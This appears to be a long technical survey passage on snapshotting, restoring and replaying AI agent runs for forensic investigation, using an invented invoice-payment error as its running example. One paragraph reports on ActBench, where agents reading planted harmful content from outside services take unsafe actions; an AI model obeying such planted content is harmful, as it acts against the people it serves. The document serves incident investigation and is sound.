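Snapshots of files and of running programs require different methods. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents software that keeps files in a stack of layers. To take a snapshot, the software freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. When the agent next edits a file, the software writes the new version to the new layer and leaves the old version underneath. To go back, it switches to the earlier stack, however many steps have passed.

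The software saves a running program by making a process checkpoint, which copies the program's memory and a list of its open files. DeltaBox and a similar system described in *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both do this with CRIU, a free Linux tool. After a restore, the program continues from the checkpoint.

The files and the process checkpoint have to come from the same moment. If someone restores only the files, a program still running may hold text in memory that no longer exists on disk. Both systems therefore capture the two together, between the agent's actions.

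In DeltaBox's tests with coding agents, an average step changed only 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. The operating system can mark each block of memory that changes, so the next checkpoint needs to include only those blocks. Normally CRIU loses track of these marks after a restore and has to copy everything again. Planarian resets the marks just before the restored program resumes. With 8 GB of data in memory, this made the first snapshot after a rollback 11 times faster.

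A snapshot that records only changes can't be fully restored without the earlier ones it builds on. LangGraph is testing a storage option that works this way. If one of those earlier snapshots is missing, the affected part of the state comes back empty, with no error message. An investigator who copies only the snapshot from just before the payment could find an empty conversation and wrongly conclude that there had been no messages.

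Automatic cleanup can remove evidence too. DeltaBox deletes snapshots that the agent's search can no longer return to. This saves space, but an investigator may want to see the abandoned attempts those snapshots recorded.

### What snapshots cost

Dong and colleagues compared several systems on coding agents that fix real software bugs by trying one approach, then going back to try another. All times are averages per operation.

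| Method | Taking a snapshot | Restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files and repeating the agent's actions | 0.31 seconds (files only) | 14.2 seconds |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1.07 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

Copying the files took only 4% of the 14.2 seconds. The software spent the rest restarting the agent and repeating its earlier commands.

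The E2B installation also saved only changes, but it had to pause or start an entire virtual machine each time. DeltaBox keeps a frozen copy of the agent's program in memory and starts new copies from it inside a machine that is already running. It is fast partly because it doesn't save the machine's operating system kernel or any files outside the task's folder.

These agents rolled back about 28 times per task. A deployed agent rarely rolls back, so the main concern is the overhead of taking snapshots that may never be used. Guo and colleagues approximated this by replaying recorded agent runs, taking a snapshot after every tool call and rolling back once at the end. Planarian added 1% to the time for nine system administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software build tasks, while full copies added 20% and 59%. Planarian's overhead was so low partly because it takes snapshots while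 the agent is waiting for the model's reply.

That is a small number of tasks on one server, but snapshots no longer seem too slow to use with a deployed agent. Even at E2B's speed of about one second per snapshot, they would add only about three seconds to the invoice agent's three tool calls.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. Hermes no longer takes checkpoints by default. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that most users never roll back and that the stored copies take up considerable space over time. This is sensible if snapshots are only for recovery, since hardly anyone wants to undo work from three weeks ago. But the firm in the invoice case discovered its loss after three weeks. A reasonable compromise would be to take a snapshot before each payment and keep it for months, and to delete the others after a few days.

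### A restored state that may never have existed

A restore doesn't bring back the whole situation. Suppose someone takes a snapshot at time c and restores it at time r. In a simplified version of Wu and colleagues' model, the agent then continues from

X = (S_c, U, E_r)

S_c is the internal state the snapshot saved. U is the internal state it didn't save, which may have kept changing since or restarted from an earlier version. E_r is the external state at the time of the restore. Each part can be genuine even if the three never existed at the same time.

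If an investigator restored the invoice agent's September checkpoint in December, the agent would have its September messages, its December memory and the corrected version of the supplier's page. It might well pay the right account, and the investigator could then mistake the September error for bad luck.

Wu and colleagues describe five ways in which such mixtures cause failures:

1. The snapshot leaves something out. An agent checks a settings file and notes that it is valid, but the file is in a temporary folder outside the snapshot. After a crash, the software rebuilds the folder from a template, and the agent uses a file that nobody has checked.
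2. The saved parts come from different moments. An agent repairs a program and notes that it passed its tests. Someone then restores the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the repair, and the agent submits the faulty version.
3. The outside world has changed. A snapshot contains a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, and the restored agent still sends them the next document.
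4. A repeated step turns out differently. An agent runs a random selection of tests before releasing a program, and one finds a fault, but the run crashes before the agent saves the result. Unless the snapshot preserved the random-number generator's position, the restored agent may pick other tests, find nothing and release the program.
5. The restored agent has no record of something it did. An agent requests a new access key from a cloud service and crashes before writing it down. After the restore it requests another, and the first key stays active without anyone keeping track of it.

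To measure how common these failures are, the researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five systems and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each of the 1,735 runs. They counted a failure only if it involved something that could affect the task's outcome. The table gives the share of runs with each failure for LangGraph, Cline and E2B.

| Failure | LangGraph | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 86% | 82% | 0% |
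| Saved parts from different moments | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Changed outside world | 29% | 0% | 16% |
| Different result when repeated | 66% | 79% | 50% |
| Unrecorded outside action | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |

In these tests, saving the whole sandbox eliminated the first two failures but not the other three. Cline did badly on the second because it can restore files and conversation separately. The systems took snapshots at different points in a run, so the percentages can't be used to tell which product is safest.

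The last row is low mainly because most tasks involved only local files, databases or simulations. An agent that pays invoices acts on the outside world in almost every run.

Words in a saved conversation can also mean something different after a restore. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in their runs that depended on things outside the snapshot, most often "now" and "current state". If the September conversation contains an instruction to use the account "currently" on the supplier's page, the restored agent would take the account from the December page.

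A snapshot also doesn't reliably show whether a payment went through. In a separate test, the researchers interrupted 96 small workflows between an outside action and the saving of its record. When the software acted before saving, recovery failed in 90 cases, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved before acting, recovery failed in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. An invoice's status in a snapshot, whether "paid" or "unpaid", may therefore be wrong, so the investigator has to check with the bank.

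Some newer systems try to prevent repeated actions. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes how one of them, Crab, gives a restored agent saved responses for actions it had already completed. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) describes software that marks an action's outcome as unknown if a crash leaves no confirmed result, and doesn't blindly retry it. Investigators can use that mark to identify which actions to check with the outside service.

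### What to copy before restoring anything

If the firm restored the agent to a point before a misdirected payment, it wouldn't get the money back and could destroy evidence. Two of Cline's three restore options delete the later messages, which may show what went wrong. According to Roo Code, a full restore can't be undone and overwrites unsaved changes in the workspace. LangGraph keeps the old checkpoint, but if the investigator resumes from just before the payment, the agent may pay again.

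Planarian can also undo some changes on outside services. Its prototype does this for databases by saving the old contents of each row before the agent changes it. A rollback overwrites the current contents with the saved ones, so the investigator should copy the database first. The saved rows are also valuable evidence, but they cover only changes made through Planarian. If the bookkeeper corrected the supplier's entry by hand, the saved rows wouldn't show the entry as it was before the correction.

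An investigator should first stop the agent from taking further actions and make sure its sandbox doesn't expire. The safest order for copying is then roughly from what disappears fastest to what lasts longest:

1. The sandbox's memory, if it is still running. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of programs that run models on a user's own computer, notes that memory can hold prompts and temporary settings that the software typically never writes to disk. An E2B snapshot saves this memory along with the files, but drops open connections, so it makes sense to note those first.
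2. The conversation, the trace and the full chain of checkpoints. OpenClaw keeps a session's transcript in a single file, as Gruber and Hilgert found, which makes it a good first choice if time is short.
3. The agent's long-term memory and settings, which later use or an update may change.
4. The workspace files, including any hidden Git copy. Hermes deletes old checkpoints once it reaches its limits, so continued work on the project can push out the ones from September.

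Someone else should save the supplier's page in the meantime, since none of these copies includes it.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) recommends recording who handled each piece of evidence and how, and computing checksums for files that no longer change. The investigator can then restore a duplicate in a separate sandbox, without the passwords or network access that would let it make a real payment.

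If the firm's agent had used LangGraph in an E2B sandbox with the default timeout, the sandbox would almost certainly have been gone by the time the supplier's reminder arrived, but the LangGraph checkpoints might still exist. If the developer had kept tool results in the saved state, the checkpoint from just before the payment would contain the text of the supplier's page as the agent received it in September.

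## How can investigators check that a replay matches what happened?

A September checkpoint helps the firm only if a run restored from it matches the original. The standard for a match depends on the kind of replay. An exact replay has to repeat the same steps, while a distributional replay has to produce the same outcomes at the same rates, even if no single rerun looks like the original.

An exact replay can establish what happened in the original run, such as which page text was in the agent's context when it chose the account, but not how likely the mistake was. Investigators can estimate that likelihood with a distributional replay, which can show whether the agent would have paid the wrong account once in a thousand invoices or once in three. They can't use it to determine which of the possible runs took place in September.

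To check an exact replay, the investigator compares it with the record. A distributional replay is harder to check. With X for the original situation and X′ for the restored one, it requires

P(y | X′) = P(y | X) for every possible outcome y

but X produced only one outcome, the one under investigation. The investigator needs other evidence about X, such as how the agent handled similar tasks at the time.

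Investigators can't tell from a tool's label what kind of replay it provides. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system whose "exact" replay mode runs the same model again on the same data, which gives identical output only if the original run was deterministic. In practice, runs often aren't, as *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) illustrates. After a connection error cut off one of the study's simulations, the researchers repeated it with the same model, prompts and seeds. The repeat differed from the original even in the part the original had completed, so they stored it as a separate run instead of attaching its ending to the original's beginning. An investigator should do the same, because a record spliced from two runs describes a run that never took place.

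Investigators may not be able to reproduce a reply exactly when the model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared four pairs of identical calls to a hosted model, using the same seed, and the two replies differed in every pair. On a server they controlled, the replies matched for all 34 calls.

### What to compare

Two runs can reach the same decision but use different tools. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes between comparing runs by their final decision, the set of tools used, the order of those tools, the arguments the agent passed to them and the results they returned. The study examined 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled faulty data records three times each, it reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. All three runs decided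 to quarantine one record with a negative trade price, but only one run also called the tool that alerts a human.

Conversely, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B repeated its exact sequence of tools in three cases but changed its decision. Some apparent agreement may have come from the test software, which filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't find one in the agent's reply.

In the invoice case, a replay could match the September run in its decision and its tools but pay a different account. It could still open the email, visit the supplier's page, make a payment and report success. The account number appears only in the tool calls' arguments, which Khatchadourian's own logs did not reliably preserve, so those logs could not have shown the difference.

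A strict comparison needs rules about what to ignore. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the recorded commands of coding agents in fresh sandboxes. After each step, they compared the printed output and changed files with the record, using 26 rules set in advance to mask details such as timestamps, temporary file paths and memory addresses. Only 70 of 94 runs matched at every step, because the others printed other values that changed between executions. The researchers replaced the runs that didn't match, which an investigator with a single incident can't do.

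### Copies that agree with one another and are still wrong

Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that copies restored from the same snapshot can all behave alike and still differ from the original run. Agreement among the copies therefore doesn't prove that the restore worked.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp used an environment from *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent fills the gaps in a schedule, such as a course timetable, using tools that look up answers in fixed files. The tools can also fail at random, at a rate the researcher chooses. To isolate the effect of the restore, Pakhomov and Nijkamp replaced the model with a script that knew the right answers and retried any failed call up to ten times. They took snapshots in 24 situations and confirmed with checksums that every restored copy was identical to its snapshot.

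They then let five restored copies continue and compared them with the live run, which had continued from the same point without a restore. The five copies matched one another in all 24 situations, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The cause was the random-number generator, which determined which tool calls failed. A computer usually produces "random" numbers by calculating a fixed sequence from a starting value, the seed. The snapshot didn't record how far the live run had got through this sequence, so a restored copy with the same seed started from the first number, and different calls failed. For example, if the live run had used 40 numbers by the time of the snapshot, its next tool call would depend on the 41st number, but the restored copy's would depend on the first.

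Every copy made the same mistake, so comparing them with one another could not reveal it. The checksums had caught all 45 changes that the researchers deliberately made to saved data, but they could not reveal this mistake because they cover only the snapshot's contents, which did not include the position in the sequence.

Once the researchers saved that position and restored it too, the copies matched the live run in all 24 situations at both failure rates. They got the same result by starting again with the same seed and repeating every recorded step up to the snapshot, which uses up the same 40 numbers. Investigators rarely have a live run to compare with, so they can use a state rebuilt this way as the reference.

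Comparing final results would have missed the problem. The finished schedule received the same grade in every condition because the script kept retrying until its calls succeeded. A model might respond less consistently than the script if a payment tool timed out, trying again in one run and looking for a different account in another.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test that, since no model took part. Their 24 situations were also designed rather than randomly sampled, so 9 in 24 isn't an estimate of how often snapshots go wrong in general. The flaw is easy to reproduce in any software that draws random numbers without saving its position in the sequence.

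The same flaw affects distributional replay differently, because those reruns should draw fresh random numbers. Losing the old position in the random sequence does no harm, but sharing a seed does, since five copies that draw the same numbers provide only one independent rerun.

A restore can also have no effect. In a separate test with AppWorld, the simulated apps used in Min and colleagues' compaction experiments, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied old database files back into place. The software kept using the databases it already held in memory and gave no error message. Only a checksum of the restored data revealed the failure.

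### An audit of 71 failed runs

Checks can be too strict as well as too lenient. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed all 71 failures in an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They reran the code the model had written at the time instead of calling the model again, so any differences came from the environment.

In one set of replays, they set the random seed once, following the benchmark's stated settings. In a second set, they also reset it before every recorded interaction. Their strictest check required the same printed output, the same database changes and the same verdict from the benchmark's grader in two separate attempts. The table shows how many of the 71 runs passed this check and two weaker ones.

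| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, databases and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Resetting the seed thus made 26 more runs pass the strictest check, but only 4 more when printed output didn't count. (One of the 71 never finished within the time limit.)

Most of this comes from login tokens, which are codes that an app issues after a login so that later requests don't need the password. AppWorld gives each token a partly random expiry time, so the token's text changes when the random numbers do. With the seed set once, 25 replays failed the strict check because a token's text differed. Liu and Lu let them continue, and 24 ended with the right databases and verdict. The other was the unfinished run.

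Four other replays matched the original printed text and verdict but left different data in the simulated phone app, including different password reset codes. The grader did not detect these differences because it tests only whether the agent completed its task.

With the seed set once, an investigator who accepted only strict matches would have kept all 41 runs with at most one login, but only 1 of the 30 with more logins. None of the 20 runs that used several apps passed, and those are the most like the work of an agent that reads a mailbox and then makes a payment.

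Comparing only the databases can miss differences in what the app did. Liu and Lu found an example in a run with 20 logins, which had passed the strictest check with both methods. The app issued 20 different tokens when the seed was set once, but issued the same token 20 times when the seed was reset each time. The agent's code printed only the first token, so both the outputs and the databases matched.

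The researchers then added a short program to both replays. It logged out with the latest token and tried to create a playlist with the first. In the replay where the tokens differed, the app created the playlist because the first token still worked. In the replay where the tokens were all the same, the app refused because logging out had cancelled the token. The app kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing databases could not have revealed the difference. When the researchers made both replays use the same token, they behaved alike.

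Two replays can match in everything an investigator has checked and still respond differently to the next action. This matters most for counterfactual reruns, where the agent takes new actions.

The order of the checks also mattered. If Liu and Lu had exported the databases after running the grader, only 35 and 58 runs would have passed the strictest check, because the grader redirected some of the export to the wrong databases. It is safer to copy the state before running any test on it.

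These results come from one old version of one benchmark, and the runs belong to only 32 families of related tasks. A trial of 12 runs from another benchmark found no discrepancies. Liu and Lu couldn't determine how the original software handled random numbers, so the 68 matches don't prove that it reset the seed each time. Because the recorded code never changed, the audit can't show how a live model would have reacted to a different token on its screen. The counts are a good guide to what can go wrong, but not to how often it goes wrong in deployed products.

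### How often failures come back

A faithful replay won't always fail again once the model runs live. Luan and colleagues ran 536 failed tasks again from the start, and the same failure returned in 68% of attempts. When they replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and then let the agents continue live, it returned in 81%. It returned in all three attempts in only 52% of cases. A language model judged whether the failures were the same and occasionally missed a real match, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

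Successful runs were no more stable. The team repeated 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A successful rerun after a single failure is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the problem has been fixed.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) first measured how stable its replays were. Canale and Soulis restored each run in a simulated online shop's back office to an earlier step, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue. They did this five times per run. They kept a failed run only if at most one of its five replays succeeded, and a successful run only if at least four did. Of 143 runs, 103 qualified. An investigator can use the same control by running the unchanged replay several times before altering anything.

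### How many reruns are enough

Five reruns are plenty for a failure that occurs most of the time, but far too few for a rare one. Suppose each rerun fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n reruns is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

Chang (2026) derives the general form of this rule in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, the result is 298.07, so the investigator needs 299 reruns.

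The same equation can also be solved for the failure rate. After n reruns without a failure, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as Carter and Woolson explain in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (2004), a paper on small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. For 100 reruns, the limit is 2.95%. Drug safety specialists use a shortcut, the "rule of 3", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives as 3 divided by the number of patients.

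| Reruns without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of missing a 1% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | less than 0.01% |

The limit stays above zero no matter how many clean reruns there are. The difference between no failures and one can also be due to chance. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills in 100 trials each and rejected any skill with a single safety stop. One version of a skill for placing a phone on a stand had no safety stops and passed. Another was rejected for having one, although the plausible ranges for the two versions' true rates of safety stops were almost the same.

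The arithmetic assumes that the investigator fixed the number of reruns in advance. Someone who keeps going until the results look convincing needs different formulas. It also assumes that the reruns are independent, which rules out reruns that share a seed or reuse stored replies. Most importantly, p is the failure rate in the restored situation. If that situation differs from the original, more reruns will estimate p more precisely but won't correct for the difference.

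### When the invoice error doesn't come back

Suppose the firm has the seven-step log from September. The investigator restores the context from just before the payment request and has the model write that request 100 times. All 100 requests use the account on the invoice, which ends in 2093, rather than the one ending in 7716.

The log is still credible after 100 clean attempts, because the bank's records show where the money went and a rare error can fail to appear in that many attempts. The agent may still be unsafe. An error rate of 3% remains plausible, which would mean 30 wrong payments a year if the agent pays 1,000 invoices. Selection also matters, because the firm is investigating this invoice only because it went wrong. An error that affects one payment in 5,000 will eventually happen to some firm, and whoever investigates it will almost certainly fail to reproduce it in 100 attempts.

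If the restored context matches the one from September, and the provider still runs the same model with the same settings, the result shows that the agent probably didn't make this mistake in a large share of such cases. It would then be hard to maintain that the context made the error nearly inevitable, for instance because the March preference always overrode the invoice.

But the error may also have failed to recur because the restored context is missing something. If the log includes the full request that the software sent to the model, or just its checksum, the investigator can compare it with the new one. Without either, the investigator can replay payments that went right and see whether they go right again. Shen and colleagues did a similar check by restarting agents from the beginning of five tasks and comparing the success rates with those of the original runs. The rates were statistically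 compatible for all five tasks, but with only eight original runs per task, the test could have detected only a large difference.

The firm could do this with its other September invoices. Suppose the agent opened the supplier's website before 38 of 40 payments that month, but the restored agent does so before only 12 of the same 40. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. Something that used to send the agent to the website, perhaps the March preference, is no longer reaching the model. Until the investigator finds it, the 100 clean attempts are not evidence about what happened in September.

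## How can investigators find which part of the history caused the failure?

Suppose the investigator finds the missing preference and puts it back, and the restored agent now pays the wrong account in 40 of 100 reruns. That reproduces the error but doesn't show which part of the history caused it, because the agent had access to the March preference, the September version of the supplier's page and weeks of conversation each time.

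Investigators can find out directly through counterfactual reruns, changing one part of the history at a time. Many published explanations of agent failures instead rely on a person or a language model to read the log and name the cause, which takes less work.

### What a log cannot show

A log shows what came before a failure, but the same thing may come before successes too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an analysis of 150 agent runs in which failure to check the work was one of the standard labels, though it was also frequent in successful runs. If the invoice agent never compared the number on the web page with the one on the invoice, that omission may not explain the failure, because the agent may also have skipped the comparison in every payment that went right.

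Counting cases isn't enough to identify what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, many of which contain planted harmful content, to see which route most often led to unsafe actions. Responses from outside services accounted for 84.9% of the unsafe actions they could classify, but 84.6% of the classified tasks used that route. After adjusting for the type of attack and behavior, they estimated that the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for services as for local files and memory, with a plausible range from 0.63 to 2.02. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the route made any difference. A company that counts its own incidents could wrongly blame the route its agents use most. If nine in ten of its agents' tasks involve web pages, about nine in ten failures will too, even if web pages are harmless.

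The log may also lack the cause. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied commands that coding agents send to a computer. Each command passes through several programs before it runs, and any of them can alter it, for instance by dropping the quotation marks around a word. The log contains the command as the model wrote it and the resulting error, so the model appears to have made a mistake. In failures from real company sessions, judgments based on logs attributed 95.1% of them to the model, although altered commands had caused more than half. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that attribution was up to 76.5% more accurate with complete traces, which include the inputs to each step, than with partial ones.

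### How often models find the faulty step

Failure attribution is researchers' term for identifying the step that caused a failure. Its first widely used benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 logs of failed runs in which people marked the decisive error. This is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to Shah, the best method at the time found the marked step in about 14% of cases.

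Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models found the marked step in 43% to 52% of the shorter logs (9 steps on average) and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones (29 steps on average). The method in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources. It found the marked step in 52.7% of cases across the whole benchmark, and its answer was within three steps of the marked one in 71.7%.

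Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the logs in *DoVer* and considered the label uncertain in 14. In many of these, the agents had tried the task several times and made a different mistake each time. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that models seemed poor at this task largely because of limitations in the benchmarks.

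Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, replays a successful run exactly up to some step, introduces one error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs that then fail. That left 12,326 runs. On 300 of the text-based ones, Deng and colleagues found the right step in up to 80.3% of cases, while simply giving a model the whole log found it in about 70%.

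These scores probably overstate how well models would do on real incidents, because introduced errors can be easier to recognize than real ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step without seeing any other step. In two of the benchmark's eight text systems, it found the introduced error in 95% and 100% of runs. It did this without comparing the error with anything earlier in the run, as an investigator would have to do.

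General-purpose models that had not trained on the benchmark's labels did not seem to rely on such clues. But on another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of introduced errors and only 20.0% of those that agents had made on their own. The two groups also involved different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Investigators deal with errors that agents made on their own, so the figure of roughly 50% is the better guide. That is high enough to help them decide which steps to test first, but too low to name a cause.

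### Testing a suspected step

DoVer, the tool that Ma and colleagues built, treats the model's reading of the log as a guess and tests it:

1. A language model divides the log into attempts, each of which begins when the agents make a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspected faulty step.
3. It writes a correction, either a better instruction to one of the agents or a revised plan.
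4. The software restores the state from just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

A guess counts as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the correction but get hardly any closer to the answer. Across three sets of tasks, mostly web research, DoVer confirmed 15% to 35% of guesses, refuted 14% to 24%, and partly confirmed a few more.

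In one case, the model's proposed explanation for a failure was that the agent couldn't find a data file. The correction was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the task failed again. This second failure refuted the explanation, which investigators might have accepted if they had only the transcript.

Between 29% and 67% of tests were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. One agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of an article but could only scroll one page at a time. After the researchers gave it a tool for this and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases.

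A correction can repair a run without showing what caused the failure. Telling the invoice agent "pay the account ending in 2093" would repair the run whatever had gone wrong, and Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each repair the same failure. A correction can also appear to work by chance. The restored invoice agent pays the right account in 60% of reruns without any correction, so a correction with no effect would succeed in at least two of three runs 65% of the time, and DoVer's rule would then count it as confirmed. Investigators can detect this by also rerunning the agent unchanged, the control that Canale and Soulis used.

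Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use reruns to produce training data. A model that has the right answer proposes a small correction to the first step of a failed run, and the software runs the rest again. If the run still fails, the model corrects the second step instead, and so on until a run succeeds. The researchers then label the step whose correction led to success as the cause of the failure. They also corrupted steps in successful runs, and collected more than 2,000 labeled failures in total.

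They then trained a small model on these to name the faulty step from the log alone. When it also received the correct answer to the task, it found the marked step in 42.9% of the shorter Who&When logs and 20.7% of the longer ones. That was slightly better than the large models of the time, but the newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested mostly do better.

For a new incident, DoVer runs a test, while AgenTracer makes a prediction based on tests of other incidents. AgenTracer's labels can be wrong by chance because its procedure stops at the first success. In the invoice case, it could easily stop at the first step, opening the email, because 60% of reruns from there succeed anyway.

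### Causal Agent Replay

In Shah's Causal Agent Replay, the investigator makes one of five kinds of intervention at a single step and lets the agent decide every later step anew. To account for chance, the investigator repeats the rerun and measures how often the outcome occurs, with a margin of error.

| Intervention | What changes at step k | Example from the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, but the same model decides again | The agent chooses the account again |
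| Action | The agent's action | The agent pays the account on the invoice |
| Observation | The tool's result | The browser returns the corrected page |
| Context | The history the agent receives | The March preference is missing |
| Policy | The model, from this step on | A newer model takes over |

Investigators can look for the decisive step by resampling. The tool keeps everything before step k as recorded, has the model decide step k again, lets the run continue, and repeats this many times. If the bad outcome becomes rarer, the run could still have gone differently at that point.

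The difficulty is that every later decision is also new. An early step can therefore seem important only because a later, truly decisive step gets another chance. Here are invented results for the four model calls in the September log:

| Step decided again | Wrong payments | Difference from the September run |
|---|---|---|
| 1: open the email | 40% | 60 points |
| 3: open the supplier's page | 40% | 60 points |
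| 5: choose the account and pay | 50% | 50 points |
| 7: report to the bookkeeper | 100% | 0 points |

In these reruns, the agent opens the supplier's page four times out of five, and then uses the number on it half the time. Opening the email has one of the largest differences, although it did no harm. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step whose difference from the original run is clearly greater than zero, which here is step 5. Shah calls this the point of commitment, the last point at which a new decision could still prevent the failure.

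Who&When and AgenTracer attribute a failure to the earliest mistake whose correction leads to success. Under that definition, the answer could be step 3 instead, because an agent that paid straight from the invoice would never have seen the wrong number. Both answers are useful, since the firm could prevent the error at step 3 and a final check of the account number belongs at step 5.

Neither answer identifies the part of the history that misled the agent. At step 5 the context contained the preference, the page text and the invoice, so having the agent decide again from the same context can't separate their effects. To separate them, the investigator has to change the context or the tool results.

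Shah tested the method only on two small simulated processes with known, built-in causes. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome, and the method identified that step. The other process failed only if two steps both went wrong. These tests show that the calculation works, but not how well the method finds the causes of real agents' failures. The demonstrations also used simulated tools, and Shah excludes tools with real side effects, such as payments.

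### Dividing an effect between two causes

The investigator now suspects the March preference and the September page. To separate their effects, the firm runs the agent from step 1 under all four combinations. The rates are invented.

| March preference | Supplier's page | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Present | September version | 40% |
| Present | Corrected version | 3% |
| Removed | September version | 2% |
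| Removed | Corrected version | 1% |

Together, the two factors raise the error rate by 39 percentage points, from 1% to 40%. Removing the preference lowers the rate by 38 points, and correcting the page lowers it by 37. If the investigator reported these drops as the two factors' contributions, they would add up to 75 points, almost twice the actual effect. If the investigator instead starts with neither factor, adding only the preference raises the rate by 2 points and adding only the September page raises it by 1, which leaves 36 of the 39 points unexplained.

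Causal Agent Replay deals with shared causes by calculating Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The method adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. With two factors there are only two orders:

preference: ½ × [(3 − 1) + (40 − 2)] = 20 points

page: ½ × [(2 − 1) + (40 − 3)] = 19 points

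The shares now add up to 39. In Shah's simulated process with two joint causes, the method gave the causes 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each, and gave an irrelevant third step about 0.

Of the 39 points, 36 occur only when both factors are present, and the Shapley method always divides such a joint effect equally. This rule makes the two shares nearly even. They don't show that the preference and the page each caused half the errors on its own, and they don't settle whether the firm or the supplier should bear the loss. The four error rates are more informative than the shares because they show that fixing either factor would have prevented almost all of the errors.

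The one-percentage-point difference between the shares also means little. It equals the difference between the 3% and 2% in the table, and an investigator would need nearly 4,000 reruns of each combination to have a good chance of detecting it, whereas the large joint effect would be obvious after 100.

Where the reruns start also matters, because the preference may affect the outcome mainly by leading the agent to the website. If the reruns began just before step 5, the page text would already be in the context, and removing the preference would test only whether it influenced the choice between the two numbers.

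The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added, reaching 1,024 for ten. Shah's tool therefore samples some of the possible orders at random, but each order still requires many runs of the agent.

### Four ways to change the history

Deleting the preference also makes the context shorter and removes a reminder that supplier payments need care. A change in the error rate could come from either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways of altering a history, which help to rule out such alternatives:

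1. Correct an error in place (healed history). If the agent had written down the wrong account number earlier in the conversation, the investigator would replace it with the right one and leave the rest alone.
2. Keep the words but change their source (provenance swap). The preference could appear as a message from the bookkeeper instead of a memory entry. If the error rate changes, the agent was responding to who seemed to be speaking.
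3. Substitute harmless text of the same length (placebo). A preference about naming invoice files could replace the one about bank details. If the errors continue, the content of the original preference probably wasn't responsible.
4. Insert the suspected cause where it was absent (counterfactual injection). The investigator could add the preference to the context of a payment that went right and see whether it now goes wrong.

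Researchers have already used each of these, for example in the experiments on long conversations that replaced past betrayals with invented cooperation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard that would require such tests for causal claims. Under it, anyone who writes that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the agent's state from before the failure, change only that part of the history, and compare the results with unchanged reruns. They should also measure and report how often restored runs match the original, since a faulty restore could also change the results.

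Under this standard, a model that only reads logs would be acceptable if its accuracy had been measured on representative cases whose causes researchers had confirmed by intervention. The benchmark scores above come closest to this, but Xu and Gao's results show how much such scores depend on the choice of test cases.

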